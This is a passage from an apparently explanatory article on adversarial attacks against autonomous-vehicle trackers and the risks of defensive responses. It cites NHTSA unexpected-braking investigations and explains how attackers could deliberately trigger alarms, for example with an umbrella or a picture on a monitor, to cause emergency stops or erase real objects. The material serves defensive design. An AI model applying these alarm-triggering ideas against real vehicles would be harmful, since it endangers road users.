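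Deleting suspicious tracks can leave the planning software with almost no information. In one *TrackShield* test under attack, the defence reduced the number of false boxes from 189,508 to 44, but the tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real ones, up from 8,263 without the defence. *TrackShield* prevents the attack from overloading the computer, but the vehicle would need another way to detect what is on the road.

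How hard the vehicle brakes also matters a lot for traffic behind it. Suppose the following driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by 9 m in that time, and the follower is then closing at 12 m/s. At 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 2 m and the closing speed is only 3 m/s.

A designer could therefore start with logging and keeping both positions, have the vehicle slow gently if the evidence persists, and reserve hard braking for obstacles that a second sensor confirms. Waiting for more frames is also less risky this way, because the vehicle has already begun to respond.

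### Unwanted braking on American roads

Investigations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) show what can happen when vehicles brake without good reason. None of these cases involves an alarm from a tracking defence, but the vehicle's response is the same.

| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
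| About 3 million Hondas, including the CR-V and Accord | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| About 250,000 Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | Still active in November 2026 |
| 258 Zoox automated vehicles | 4 | 4 | Closed in March 2025 after a recall |

These numbers are not false positive rates, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, and some reported incidents may have had other causes. Publicity also affects how many incidents people report. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that complaints about Teslas coincided with media coverage and the opening of the investigation.

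Tesla drivers typically reported that unexpected braking cut their speed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. That is a deceleration of 1.5 to 9 m/s². They usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, which nobody can do in an empty driverless car. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated danger, but stressed that it had not ruled out a defect. Only three incidents had been reported in 2026 by then.

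The number of Honda reports comes from Carrier Management (2024), which also mentions 93 injury incidents. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall. According to NHTSA, Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limitations, while many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or called it normal. A separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport covers 475 reports and three alleged crashes. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists that investigation as pending.

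Daimler told NHTSA that most false activations were very brief and reduced speed by only 5 mph, but the agency's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 13 reports of injury and one involving a death. Drivers quoted by Trucking Dive described braking near bridges and overhead signs. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that trucks sometimes stopped completely in their lane and that the investigation remains active.

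The choice of braking system seems to matter. One supplier's system had a much lower claim rate than Daimler's own systems on the same truck models, so difficult roads alone don't explain the number of false activations. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Daimler what its false positive requirements are, how it handles false target tracks and when a driver can override the brakes.

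According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), all four Zoox collisions involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard. NHTSA (2025) explains in the recall notice that harmless events could trigger this, including a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. A software update fixed the problem.

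A wrong sensor setting can have a similar effect. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes truck software that used the wrong mounting position for its radar, so the trucks could brake for slow or stationary objects in the lane to their left. Comparing the radar data with camera tracks might reveal this error, but the disagreement would look much like tracker hijacking.

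### Triggering alarms on purpose

An attacker can also trigger an alarm deliberately to exploit the response to it. This is usually much easier than evading the check, because the attacker only needs a high suspicion score and doesn't have to move the track while keeping the score below the threshold. An ordinary umbrella was often enough to trigger VOGUES, and a normal picture of a person on a monitor usually triggered PercepGuard if the picture fooled the detector.

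If the vehicle brakes hard after every alarm, an attacker can cause an emergency stop without hijacking a track. If the vehicle deletes suspicious tracks, an attacker can make a real object disappear from the planning software. A higher detection rate makes both attacks more reliable.

Warnings between connected vehicles have the same weakness. In *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection on Intersection Movement Assist using One-Class Classification*, Ying, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed an attack that falsifies GPS positions to trigger collision warnings for vehicles entering a roundabout. They point out that fake warnings could increase rear-end crashes.

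To limit the disruption, the vehicle can continue to record every alarm and keep both possible positions, but brake hard only when other evidence confirms an obstacle. Limiting the response in this way is safer than ignoring alarms after the first few, which would let an attacker cause several harmless ones before starting the real attack.

Logs from several vehicles could also help find the cause of an alarm. A patch beside the road may trigger alarms in many vehicles at the same place, while random errors are more spread out. An overhead sign can produce the same pattern as a patch, so the operator still has to inspect the location before treating the alarms as an attack.
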